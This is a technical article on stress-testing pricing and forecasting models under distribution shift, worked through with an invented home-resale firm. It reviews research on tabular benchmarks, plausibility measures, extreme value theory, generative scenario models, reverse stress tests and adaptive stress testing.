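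Suppose the invented firm replaces its trees with a neural network and trains it ten times with different seeds. All ten versions miss by about 2% on held-out sales. On the withheld slow months, one version under-predicts by 1%, another over-predicts by 7%, and the rest fall in between. A tester who trained only one version could have gotten any of these results. A good result also may not apply to the version the firm uses for bidding, which it trained separately on all the data.

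Repeating the test takes computing time but is otherwise simple. When the versions' forecasts differ, the firm can add a requirement that the data did not supply, for example that a steeper fall in the market must lower the forecast. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such requirements need not reduce held-out accuracy. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem with the invented firm's tree model, because its forecast will be flat below the lowest growth rate in its data whatever the seed, and ten versions would all make the same error.

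### How much accuracy tabular models lose

Most measurements of how much models degrade come from benchmarks in which models predict a yes-or-no outcome from a table. The drop is measured in percentage points of accuracy, which do not translate directly into pricing errors.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran the largest early comparison, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, each time withholding a group such as a region, a school or a type of insurance. The strongest ordinary tree-based models lost between 1.25 and 34.49 percentage points of accuracy on the withheld groups, with a median of about 5. In the two tasks closest to pricing, the loss was 22.58 points for predicting who would repay a home equity loan when the test borrowers had a different estimated risk level, and 1.25 points for predicting income in a new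 region. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because the researchers included a task only if good models lost accuracy on it.

Several of the 19 methods train a model to withstand shift. For example, distributionally robust optimisation selects the model that performs best in the worst case among distributions close to the training data. No method eliminated the gap in accuracy between familiar and withheld cases. Some narrowed it, but only by lowering accuracy on familiar cases. A firm that judged such a method by the size of the gap alone would see an improvement, even though prices had not become more accurate for any customer.

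Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a large collection of tables, then takes a firm's past cases as context without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three of the TableShift tasks. They report losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC and accuracy are different scales, so the smaller numbers do not show that the new models are more robust. The study is also small and contradicts itself, stating in one place that every model got worse on every dataset and in another that some improved slightly.

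Foundation models also make it harder to withhold a condition. Loza and colleagues classify several of the nine models as trained on real tables. If one of those tables covered the 2008 housing market, the model will have trained on data from that market even if a tester removes 2008 from the firm's own records.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation

The remedy for a loss depends on whether it comes from covariate shift or concept shift. If the inputs have changed (covariate shift), a model that extrapolates better might be enough. If the same inputs now go with different prices (concept shift), no model can learn the new relation from the old data.

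Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, set out to separate the two. They trained models on one state, city or year and tested them on another, using census and traffic data. To split the loss, they compared the two populations on inputs common to both, where a remaining difference in outcomes must come from a changed relation. These are six of their cases:

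| Trained on → tested on | Outcome predicted | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Changed address in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
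| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

Concept shift caused most of the loss in every move to a new place, but not in the one move to a later year. Across 169 pairs with losses above 8 points, it was the main cause in at least 80% (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are often responsible. In the Puerto Rican case, they noticed that the relation between inputs and outcome had changed most for educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, and guessed that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1, but made no significant difference when they tested the model on South Dakota.

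Time to sell could be such an input for the invented firm. But the firm would have to think of it, and its records would need some variation in selling times for the model to learn from.

In Gardner and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, the loss had a correlation of about 0.7 with changes in the mix of outcomes, such as the share of borrowers who repay. They found no clear relation between the loss and either covariate shift or concept shift. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because either kind of shift can change the mix of outcomes. Liu and colleagues' method is more direct, but it works only where the two populations overlap. If a firm had never recorded a market falling by 3% a month, the method could not separate the causes of a loss in such a market.

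The studies also differ on whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two across all tasks pooled together. An easy task tends to give high scores on both measures, so that figure is of limited help to a firm choosing among models for a single task. Liu and colleagues compared models within each pair of places and found that the relationship was weak where concept shift dominated. For example, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico.

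The studies agree that robust training methods do not reliably help. Liu and colleagues' paper, since retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and last revised in August 2025, states in its abstract that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the range of shifts the method was designed to withstand. For a firm with a limited budget, looking for a missing input or collecting cases from the new market is probably a better use of money than robust training. In the Puerto Rican example, adding 250 cases chosen at random improved accuracy less than adding 250 from the group where the relation had changed most.

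### Financial models across calm and stressed periods

Banks face a version of this problem when they test whether they could survive a recession. They need a model that predicts how likely borrowers are to default in a given economic scenario, but they have few recessions to learn from. Guth (2022), in *Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests*, compared 43 such models on Austrian companies from 2002 to 2019. The data cover only 69 quarters but include the financial crisis of 2008, when the average default probability peaked at 6%, and the European debt crisis that followed.

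Guth fitted each model to data up to a given quarter, forecast defaults beyond it, then added newer data and repeated the process. Some models beat Bayesian model averaging, the standard method, which combines many candidate models, weighting each by how well it predicts. Combining forecasts in other ways could also improve accuracy.

This is closer than a random split to how a bank uses a model, but it is not a pure test of unseen crises because a model has already learned from 2008 by the time it reaches the debt crisis. The models also receive the actual values of GDP, unemployment and the other inputs, so their scores don't include errors in forecasting the economy. Guth argues that the results apply to other European countries because their economies moved in similar ways. This is plausible, but it also means that those countries would add few independent crises.

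Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, divided consumer loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods, using an index of expected stock-market volatility. The model for each period had an AUROC of 1.0000. Baviskar then made small changes to the inputs, chosen to mislead the models. AUROC fell by 0.0446 in the calm period and by 0.0877, or 1.97 times as much, in the stressed one.

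The paper concludes that stress alone does not make the models worse, but its design cannot support that conclusion. Each model was trained and tested on loans from the same period, so neither was tested on a condition missing from its training data. A withheld-condition test would have trained a model on loans from the calm period and scored it on loans from the stressed period.

The perfect scores are another reason for caution. A model cannot normally rank borrowers by default risk without a single mistake, and a score of 1.0000 often means that an input reveals the outcome, such as a record of payments made after the loan began. Baviskar instead attributes the score to how well the sampled inputs separate borrowers who default from those who don't. The doubling also depends on the measure. After the changes, accuracy fell slightly more in the calm period than in the stressed one, and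 expected losses rose by $334 a loan in the calm period, compared with $320 in the stressed one.

### Conditions that nobody has recorded

Failure on a withheld condition is strong evidence of a weakness in the model, provided the comparison model did well on the same kind of case. Success is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar conditions, because testers can withhold only conditions that have already been recorded.

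The hypothetical firm's managers want to operate at growth rates down to -3% a month, which is 2.5 percentage points below anything in their data. The records span only 2 points, so no split of them can test a gap that large. A large number of sales can also make the test seem more thorough than it is. If the 5,000 slow-month sales came from only two slowdowns, the sales within each would have involved the same mortgage rates and similarly nervous buyers, so the test would cover only two sets of market conditions.

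The linear model passed when the tester withheld the slow months, and it would pass on most other splits of the same records. But no split could reveal the error it makes when homes take seven months to sell, because every home in the records sold in four months.

A longer history helps only if it includes conditions like those the system will later face. If Zillow had withheld data from the 2008 crash from training, it could have tested how its models performed when prices fell. But its losses in 2021 followed an unprecedented rise in prices that then slowed, so Zillow would have needed simulated data to test its models on that sequence beforehand.

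## Building scenarios that the data do not contain

To test a pricing system in a market that nobody has recorded, a tester has to construct a scenario, which is a full set of input values describing a situation in which the system must set prices. "Prices fall by 2% a month" is only part of a scenario, because the tester still has to choose a value for every other input.

For the invented home-resale firm, the most important other input is how long homes take to sell. Its own homes have always resold after four months, but public listings show how long other sellers in the area wait. Suppose this wait averages 40 days, and when it lengthens, the firm's homes take the same number of extra days to sell.

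### Replaying a crisis or writing a new one

The easiest scenario to build is a replay of a past crisis. The tester collects the path each input followed during the crisis, applies it to today's homes and runs the model. Banks have replayed the 1987 stock market crash, the 1997 Asian crisis and the 2008 financial crisis. *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti, 2017) calls the method objective because the events really happened, but warns that an old crisis may not be relevant under present conditions.

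Replaying a past crisis also requires judgment. Suppose the wait for a sale rose from 60 days to 120 in that crisis, and it is 40 days now. The tester has to choose between adding the same 60 days, which gives a scenario of 100 days, and doubling the wait, which gives 80. Some of the pricing system's current inputs may not have existed at the time, so the tester has to make up their values.

A replayed crisis goes beyond a model's training data only if that data doesn't already cover it. The 2008 crash would be new to the invented firm's model, but not to one trained on sales since 2005. A crisis from a different market can also be new. Natural gas and electricity had traded below zero a year before oil did, so an oil broker could have used negative prices as a test scenario.

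Experts can write scenarios for events that have never happened anywhere. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (2021) describes scenarios as stories about how the future might develop, built on a coherent set of assumptions. At the invented firm, a specialist might imagine that the largest local employer closes, then write down what would happen to each input and why. A colleague would check the scenario for contradictions.

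Building these scenarios takes staff time, so a firm will usually have only a few. Gao and colleagues add that experts find it hard to judge whether an event would be damaging when nobody knows how the inputs affect the portfolio. An expert may therefore stress the input they worry about most, even if the system is more sensitive to another.

### Statistical models of extremes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events larger than those on record will occur. The tester chooses a high threshold *u*, keeps only the cases beyond it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

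P(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *X* is the size of the event, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ, the tail index, sets how slowly the probability falls as the excess grows. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

Suppose the invented firm buys a regional price index covering 300 months, and prices fell by more than 0.5% in 15 of them. With σ at 0.4 percentage points, the curve gives these estimates:

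| Monthly fall in prices | Expected frequency if ξ = 0 | Expected frequency if ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.7% | Once in 33 years | Once in 14 years |
| More than 3% | Once in 860 years | Once in 56 years |

Fifteen months are too few to choose between the two columns, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.26. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) similarly notes that the performance of Pareto-GAN, a scenario generator that uses extreme value theory, can depend on an accurate tail index, which is hard to estimate in practice.

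A tester also needs the other inputs to move sensibly when prices fall this far. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) uses theory to set the overall size of the shock and a generative model, trained on past extremes, to divide it among the inputs. The method can therefore produce shocks larger than any on record, but it would probably miss a crisis in which the inputs moved together in a new way.

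### Carrying one shock through to the other inputs

A causal model describes which inputs affect which others, and by how much. The tester changes one input and uses the model to work out how the others change. Suppose the invented firm's analyst estimates that each percentage-point rise in mortgage rates lowers monthly price growth by 1.1 points and adds 9.5 days to the wait for a sale. If rates rise by two points, growth falls from its average of 0.5% to -1.7%, and the wait rises from 40 days to 59.

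Growth might also fall to -1.7% if banks cut the prices of foreclosed homes to get rid of them, but with a wait of 30 days. A correlation estimated from past data mixes these causes together, so it doesn't show which wait goes with which cause. A tester can work this out from a causal model if the model's arrows and coefficients are right.

Gao and colleagues try to learn the links in a causal network from financial data. Following the philosopher Patrick Suppes, they treat one event as a possible cause of another if it comes earlier and the other is more likely after it. Two events can meet these conditions without one causing the other. For example, a fall in house prices may be more likely after a drop in viewings only because higher mortgage rates caused both. The method therefore also filters out links that seem spurious. It then samples scenarios from the resulting network and uses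 a classifier to pick out those that would damage a given portfolio.

The network's variables take only two values, such as above or below a threshold, so it can combine events that never occurred together, but it cannot produce a fall of 3% if the largest recorded fall is 0.5%. The analyst's equations can reach any value, but only if the analyst assumes that the effect of mortgage rates stays the same far outside the data.

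A shock may also pass through several models. A firm might use one model to predict the selling time, a second to predict the price and a rule to set the bid. In *Bayesian Stress Testing of Models in a Classification Hierarchy*, Hasan and Kelly (2020) change the distribution of an input, run samples through the whole chain, and measure how much the distribution of outputs changes. Their measure is relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In a toy example with three inputs, it was 0.21 after they changed one input, 0.99 after they changed a second as well, and 1.135 after they changed all three. Testing the inputs one at a time would have missed much of the effect.

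However, the amount an output changes does not show whether it is wrong. Moving growth from -1% to -3% would not change the output of the invented firm's tree model, so the relative entropy would be zero even though the model should have responded.

### Measuring how plausible a scenario is

Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, defines a severe scenario as one that should have an adverse effect if it happens, and a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible probability of happening. To judge plausibility, a tester needs a way to compare scenarios in which several inputs change at once.

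A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a scenario lies from the average, given how the inputs usually move together. For a scenario *r*, with average μ and covariance matrix Cov, it is:

Maha(*r*) = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (*r* − μ)]

With only two inputs, the tester can write each as a number of standard deviations from its average, *z*₁ and *z*₂. If ρ is their correlation, the formula becomes:

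Maha² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose monthly price growth in the invented records has an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, while days on the market have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is -0.6, so homes tend to take longer to sell when growth is low. Growth of -1.7% is 3.14 standard deviations below average. If days on the market stay at 40, the scenario's distance from the average, adjusted for the correlation, is √(3.14² / 0.64), or 3.9. If days on the market rise to 59, which is 1.9 standard deviations above average, the distance is only 3.1.

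The second scenario contains two unusual values instead of one, but it is more plausible because the two usually occur together. If the inputs followed a joint normal distribution, a distance of 3.1 or more would occur about once in 140 months, and one of 3.9 or more about once in 2,200.

The more plausible scenario is also harder on the invented firm's models, as the first two rows show:

| Invented scenario | Price growth | Days on market | Distance | Tree model's forecast | Linear model's forecast |
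|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only growth changes | -1.7% | 40 | 3.9 | 5.0% too high | 0.3% too low |
| Mortgage rates rise | -1.7% | 59 | 3.1 | 6.1% too high | 0.8% too high |
| Banks sell foreclosed homes | -1.7% | 30 | 4.8 | 4.4% too high | 0.8% too low |
| Market freezes | -2.0% | 130 | 9.3 | 12.9% too high | 5.9% too high |

A tester who changed growth but not the number of days waited would find the tree model's error right at the 5% tolerance. If the tester also lengthened the wait, the error would clearly exceed the tolerance.

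Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, prove that setting each unstressed input to its expected value given the stressed inputs produces the smallest possible distance. In the invented example, the expected rise in days is 0.6 × 3.14, or 1.9 standard deviations. The proof assumes an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution. This method also relies on past correlations, so it would never produce the foreclosure scenario, in which growth and days both fall.

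### The worst loss within a fixed distance

Breuer and colleagues use the distance to replace hand-picked scenarios with a search. The tester sets a limit *k*, considers every scenario whose distance is no more than *k*, and looks for the one with the lowest expected profit:

minimise expected profit(*r*) subject to Maha(*r*) ≤ *k*

They tried this on portfolios of 100 loans worth 1 million euros in total, some in euros and some in Swiss francs. The borrowers earned euros, so a stronger franc made the franc loans harder to repay. As the hand-picked scenario, they chose a 3% fall in GDP, which lies at a distance of 5.42, and compared it with the worst scenario at the same distance. These are the results for borrowers with the lower of two credit ratings:

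| Portfolio | Expected profit, average conditions | GDP falls by 3% | Worst scenario at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Loans in francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | -€98,101 |

The fall in GDP reduced the profit on the franc loans by only 51 euros. A bank that had tested the loans only against a recession would have thought them very safe, even though an equally plausible move in the exchange rate could cost it more than the 8% of capital that regulators required it to hold against them.

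The worst scenario can also change direction as the distance limit rises. For franc loans to borrowers with the better rating, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's interest margin. Within a distance of 6, it was a much stronger franc, which pushed borrowers into default. A tester who used only the lower limit would have prepared for a weaker franc and missed the defaults caused by a much stronger one.

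Among falling markets within a distance of 3.14, the invented firm's tree model does worst when growth is -1.7% and the wait is 62 days. Its forecast is then 6.2% too high. The linear model does worst when growth is -1.5% and the wait is 68 days, but its forecast is then only 1.2% too high. A tester therefore has to repeat the search for each model. A grid of scenarios is enough for two inputs, but dozens of inputs require an automated search.

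Earlier researchers had set the limit by probability instead, for example by choosing the region that contains 95% of all outcomes. Breuer and colleagues object that the maximum loss then depends on how many inputs the tester includes. Two managers who examined the same bonds, one with 150 inputs and one with 310, would report maximum losses that differed by a factor of 1.4. A fixed distance avoids this, but it can be too strict when there are many inputs. The average squared distance equals the number of inputs, so with 30 inputs an ordinary month lies about 5.5 from the average, and a limit of 3 would exclude nearly every month on record.

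Breuer and colleagues claim that their search cannot miss a scenario that is plausible but has not yet happened. The claim holds only if the estimated averages and correlations are right. The search can find new combinations and larger shocks, but its measure of plausibility comes from past data.

### Changing the whole distribution

A tester may be less worried about a single bad month than about bad months becoming more common. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, therefore search over whole probability distributions instead of single scenarios. They start from a best-guess distribution P₀ and allow any distribution P whose relative entropy from it is at most *k*:

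I(P‖P₀) = Σ P(*r*) log [P(*r*) / P₀(*r*)] ≤ *k*

Among these distributions, they look for the one with the lowest expected profit. If *X*(*r*) is the profit in scenario *r*, the solution usually has a simple form:

P(*r*) = P₀(*r*) × e^(θ*X*(*r*)) / constant

The parameter θ is negative, so scenarios with low profits become more likely. The tester adjusts θ until the relative entropy reaches *k*.

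The invented firm's model B loses heavily in slumps but still earns an average of $900 a home if slumps make up 5% of periods. With *k* at 0.07, the worst distribution raises the share of slumps to about 15%, and the firm loses an average of $3,300 a home. The managers can then ask whether they are sure that slumps are rarer than that.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013) describe several limits of the method in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. The tester must choose *k* by hand. If *k* is too large, the bound stops restricting anything. For model B, this happens when *k* reaches −log 0.05, or about 3.0, at which point the worst distribution makes a slump certain. If large losses become rarer too slowly, the worst expected loss is infinite however small *k* is. This is true of the generalised Pareto curve with ξ above zero, unless the loss is capped.

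More importantly for unfamiliar conditions, the method can only change the probabilities of scenarios that P₀ already allows, because giving any probability to a scenario that P₀ rules out makes the relative entropy infinite. If the invented firm used its own records as P₀, no value of *k* would produce growth below -0.5%. Breuer and Csiszár do not consider this a serious obstacle, because the tester can add distributions close to the permitted ones with little effect on the result. But a slump far outside the records is not close to them and would change the result a lot. The tester has to add such a slump to P₀ first, using one of the other sources.

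### Scenarios from generative models

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones that resemble them. One type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), has a generator and a second network that is trained alongside it to distinguish its output from real data. An ordinary GAN can simulate calm markets realistically but crises poorly, because crises make up so little of its training data.

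In Tail-GAN, which Rama Cont and colleagues developed, the second network scores generated market scenarios by two measures of the losses they would cause. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only a small share of cases, such as 1%, and expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases. Tail-GAN should therefore reproduce the bad outcomes in its data more faithfully than an ordinary GAN. But even a perfect version would only match past losses, so it offers little help if the records contain no crisis.

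*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* develops the idea for scenarios that depend on current conditions and is designed to rely less on a fixed set of test portfolios. It argues that users should judge a generator not only by its fit in the tail but by whether it reproduces what matters for their decision. For a home-resale firm, that would include how long homes take to sell when prices fall.

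Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps, also have trouble with rare events. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) notes that generators are usually trained for a good overall fit, which leaves their rare outcomes sensitive to noise in training. A version of the model saved a little earlier or later may produce different extremes. The paper pools samples from several saved versions, which makes the extremes more stable but adds no information about crises missing from the data.

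*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) searches directly for damaging scenarios. Its system, GRID, generates 12-month paths for six financial variables, including stock market volatility, interest rates and the NASDAQ-100 index. A separate model predicts the return on American stocks over the following year. GRID learns to generate paths in proportion to their predicted loss, so a path with a predicted loss of 20% should appear twice as often as one with a loss of 10%. A system that only maximised the loss might generate the same crash repeatedly.

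The data run from 1996 to 2023, and the tests cover the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 crash. Serruya and Katz report that GRID's scenarios were more diverse and realistic than those of the rival methods, and covered extreme losses better. But the model that predicts losses is weak, with an R² of -0.48 for the dot-com crash, 0.09 for 2008 and -0.86 for COVID-19, where 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than always predicting the average. They regard such errors as normal in finance and argue that sampling in proportion to the loss makes GRID less sensitive to them. This sampling may explain why the scenarios are varied, but it does not show that the ones GRID favours are the most harmful.

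GRID also limits each monthly change to roughly the largest that Serruya and Katz found in the training data, so it can create new sequences but not much larger monthly changes. With the same limit, a generator trained on the invented firm's records could produce 12 consecutive months of -0.5% growth, a total fall of 5.8% that the firm has never seen. It could not produce a single month of -1.7%, so it would never trigger the tree model's error. Judging realism partly by how well the paths match real crises also favours repeats of past crises over new kinds.

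Some researchers generate hard cases for a forecasting model instead of market crises. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) trained forecasting models on three collections totalling 49,794 monthly series and labelled the 10% of series with the largest errors as hard. They described each series with 42 statistics, such as the strength of its trend, and trained a second model to predict from these statistics which series would be hard. Because hard series were rare, they created synthetic ones to train the second model on. This raised its AUROC from 0.516 (close to guessing) to 0.728 on one collection, from 0.566 to 0.713 on another, and from 0.730 to 0.787 on the third.

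The synthetic cases helped, but they recombine known ones. The method takes the statistics of a hard series and moves them part of the way towards those of a similar series. This produces a list of statistics rather than a series, so a tester cannot feed it to the forecasting model. The method is useful for finding which familiar conditions cause trouble.

A tester could also use a language model to draft scenarios. The model could suggest causes and side effects that the firm's experts had overlooked, but it would have been trained on accounts of past crises. An expert would still need to check each scenario, and the numbers should come from data or a stated causal model.

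### How severe a scenario should be

Every plausibility limit in this section depends on data, and data from calm periods make crises look impossible. In the invented example, the frozen market lies at a distance of 9.3. Under a normal distribution, the expected wait for such a month is longer than the age of the universe. A tester who set the limit at 4 would exclude this scenario, although it is the only one in the table that makes the linear model fail.

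Suppose the firm then adds older records, so that 10% of the months now resemble the frozen market. The average, standard deviations and correlation all change, and the same scenario now lies at a distance of 2.8. The firm's risk has not changed, but a scenario that seemed impossible is now well within the limit.

Banks went through something similar in 2007. According to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Gao and colleagues, banks' average losses never exceeded their value at risk between December 2003 and April 2007, but did so six times between June 2007 and March 2008.

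Removing the limits altogether does not work either. If prices fell by 10% a month and homes took a year to sell, the linear model's forecast would be more than twice the realised price. Any system that assumes a reasonably quick sale would fail this test, so the result would not help managers choose between models. Breuer and colleagues add that implausible scenarios can discredit the exercise.

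Regulators have not settled how severe a stress scenario should be. Dallari and Gattini (2026) note that critics call official stress tests both too mild and implausibly severe. They compared a decade of adverse scenarios from the European Banking Authority, which runs the EU's bank stress tests, with a range of forecasts for economic growth. Growth in the scenarios was consistently below the 10th percentile of the forecasts, except in 2021 and 2023.

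Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, rank the scenarios differently, using a measure related to relative entropy. The measure ranges from 0.5, when a model's usual shocks need no shift to produce the scenario, to 1, when they need an extreme one. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. By this measure, 2023 was the harshest of the four tests they compared, though it is one of Dallari and Gattini's two exceptions.

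The difference probably comes from the baseline each measure uses. Financial stress was already high when the 2023 scenario began, so forecasts that account for it include more bad outcomes, and the scenario stands out less. When Figueres and colleagues used such forecasts, they also found the 2025 scenario more severe than the 2023 one. Calling a scenario severe therefore means little unless the tester states the baseline.

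A tester can avoid some of this dispute by reporting the distance at which each model first fails instead of choosing a limit. In falling markets, the invented firm's tree model first exceeds its tolerance at a distance of 2.8 and its linear model at 5.9. The linear model is more robust by this measure, whether the managers set the limit at 3 or 5. The distances are still based on the firm's records of calm markets, so the tester should recalculate them with data from a region or period that had a crisis.

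Scenarios beyond any reasonable limit are still worth running if someone can explain how they would happen. A sharp rise in mortgage rates could freeze the market, however unlikely that looks from the firm's records. Managers may decide not to pay for a model that can price homes in a frozen market, but they can at least set a waiting time at which automated bidding stops.

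## Searching for failing scenarios and estimating how likely they are

If a system has only two inputs, a tester can run a grid of scenarios and see where it fails. But a grid with 10 values for each of 20 inputs would contain 10²⁰ scenarios, so for a realistic pricing system the tester needs a program that chooses which ones to run. Most of the programs described below come from research on aircraft and self-driving cars. A tester can also use them on a pricing system because they treat it as a black box, only supplying inputs and observing outputs.

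### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification is the search for any scenario that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the most probable failing scenario. Failure probability estimation measures how often the system would fail if a tester drew scenarios at random from a stated distribution.

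The invented firm's tree model fails when its forecast is more than 5% too high. The first task, finding a failing scenario, is completed by the frozen market, with growth of -2% a month and a wait of 130 days. The most likely failing scenario is much milder, with growth of about -1.5% a month and a wait of 59 days. If growth and the wait follow the joint normal distribution assumed earlier, the probability of failure is about 0.0023 a month, or about one failure every 36 years.

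A developer fixing faults can start with any failure. A manager deciding when to stop automated bidding needs to know the most likely failure, and one deciding whether to accept the risk needs to know the probability of failure. Finding a failure does not by itself show that a system is bad. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester can almost always find one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

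### Starting from an unacceptable loss

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable loss and searches for scenarios that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the loss. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) searches for the combination of market shocks that best fits both the loss and the historical relationships among the inputs.

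The invented firm can afford to lose $9 million on 1,000 homes, which corresponds to forecasts that are 5% too high. For each growth rate, the tester works backwards from this limit to find the wait at which the tree model's error reaches 5%. The last column gives each scenario's distance from average conditions, the plausibility measure from the previous section.

| Monthly price growth | Days on market when the error reaches 5% | Distance |
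|---|---|---|
| -2.0% | 22 | 6.1 |
| -1.7% | 40 | 3.9 |
| -1.47% | 59 | 2.8 |
| -1.3% | 78 | 3.8 |
| -1.0% | 125 | 9.3 |

All five scenarios cause the same loss, but the third is by far the most plausible. A manager who looked only at growth would stop automated bidding at -1.7%, and the firm would still be buying homes when the most likely failure occurred.

Banks apply the same idea to their portfolios. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) finds the most likely market conditions given that the loss on a bank's currency holdings exceeds a threshold. *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (2022) covers losses that arrive at random times, as insurance claims do, and looks for the whole probability distribution that leads to the bad outcome instead of a single scenario.

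*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) sets out the steps of a reverse stress test for a bank's business loans. The bank first chooses its inputs, including an index of geopolitical risk, and estimates how they vary together. It then models how a scenario would change each borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default. From these it calculates its capital ratio, which compares the capital available to absorb losses with the bank's risk-weighted assets. Finally, an optimiser finds the most probable scenario that pushes the ratio below a threshold.

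The method was timely because the European Central Bank had announced a reverse stress test for 2026, asking 110 banks which geopolitical events could reduce their capital by at least 300 basis points. Hurlin and colleagues treat this as a 3% relative cut in the capital ratio, so a bank with a ratio of 15% would reach the threshold at 14.55%. A fall of 300 basis points in a ratio normally means three percentage points, which would put the threshold at 12%. The search would return a much milder scenario for 14.55% than for 12%, so a tester has to define the loss carefully before working back from it.

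Hurlin and colleagues also calculate the probability of a shock at least as far from average as the one they find. This probability measures how plausible the shock is, not how likely the model is to fail. In the home-resale example, a shock at a distance of 2.8 or more has a probability of about 0.018, but most such shocks, such as a boom in prices, don't harm the firm. The probability of a shock that makes the tree model fail is about one-eighth of that.

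### Optimising over the inputs

To search efficiently, a program needs a measure of how close it is to finding a failure. Corso and colleagues describe using a cost function, which gives each scenario a score that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For the tree model, the score could be 5% minus the over-prediction. The program runs a few scenarios, tries new ones near those with the lowest scores, and repeats until a score drops below zero.

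To find the most likely failure, the program can change its goal once it has found any failure at all:

c′(*x*) = c(*x*) if c(*x*) ≥ ε

c′(*x*) = −p(*x*) if c(*x*) < ε

Here c(*x*) is the original cost of scenario *x*, ε is the level below which the system has failed (zero for the tree model), and p(*x*) is the scenario's likelihood. Minimising c′ pushes the program first towards a failure, then towards more likely failures.

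The program may run thousands of invented scenarios, so the reference check has to be automatic. In the home-resale example, a formula calculates the "realised" price by compounding the monthly growth over the time the home takes to sell. A second model or a metamorphic rule could also work, as long as it measures how far the price is from failing. If the check returns only a pass or a fail, all passing scenarios get the same score, and the program can only search at random until it finds a failure.

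### Failures that build up over several months

So far, each scenario has used one growth rate for the whole time a home is on the market. Suppose the invented firm bids when prices are growing by 0.5% a month, but growth then varies each month until the home sells. Both models forecast a rise of about 2% over four months. If prices fall by 2.8% instead, the forecast is 5% too high.

Four months of -0.7% growth would cause this drop. If monthly growth is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7%, about one month in 24 is that bad or worse. No single month needs to be extreme, so a tester who looked only for extreme months could miss the failure.

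Adaptive stress testing looks for sequences like this using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the program chooses a change in the environment at each step. A simulator applies the change, lets the system respond, and returns the likelihood of the change and whether the system has failed.

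Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

- log p(*x* | *s*) for each step before the end, where *x* is the change and *s* is the current state of the simulation
- *R*, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* measures how far it was from failing

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely one. In the invented example, the program chooses each month's growth, and *d* is the gap between the forecast error and 5%. The most likely failing sequence is growth of -0.7% in all four months.

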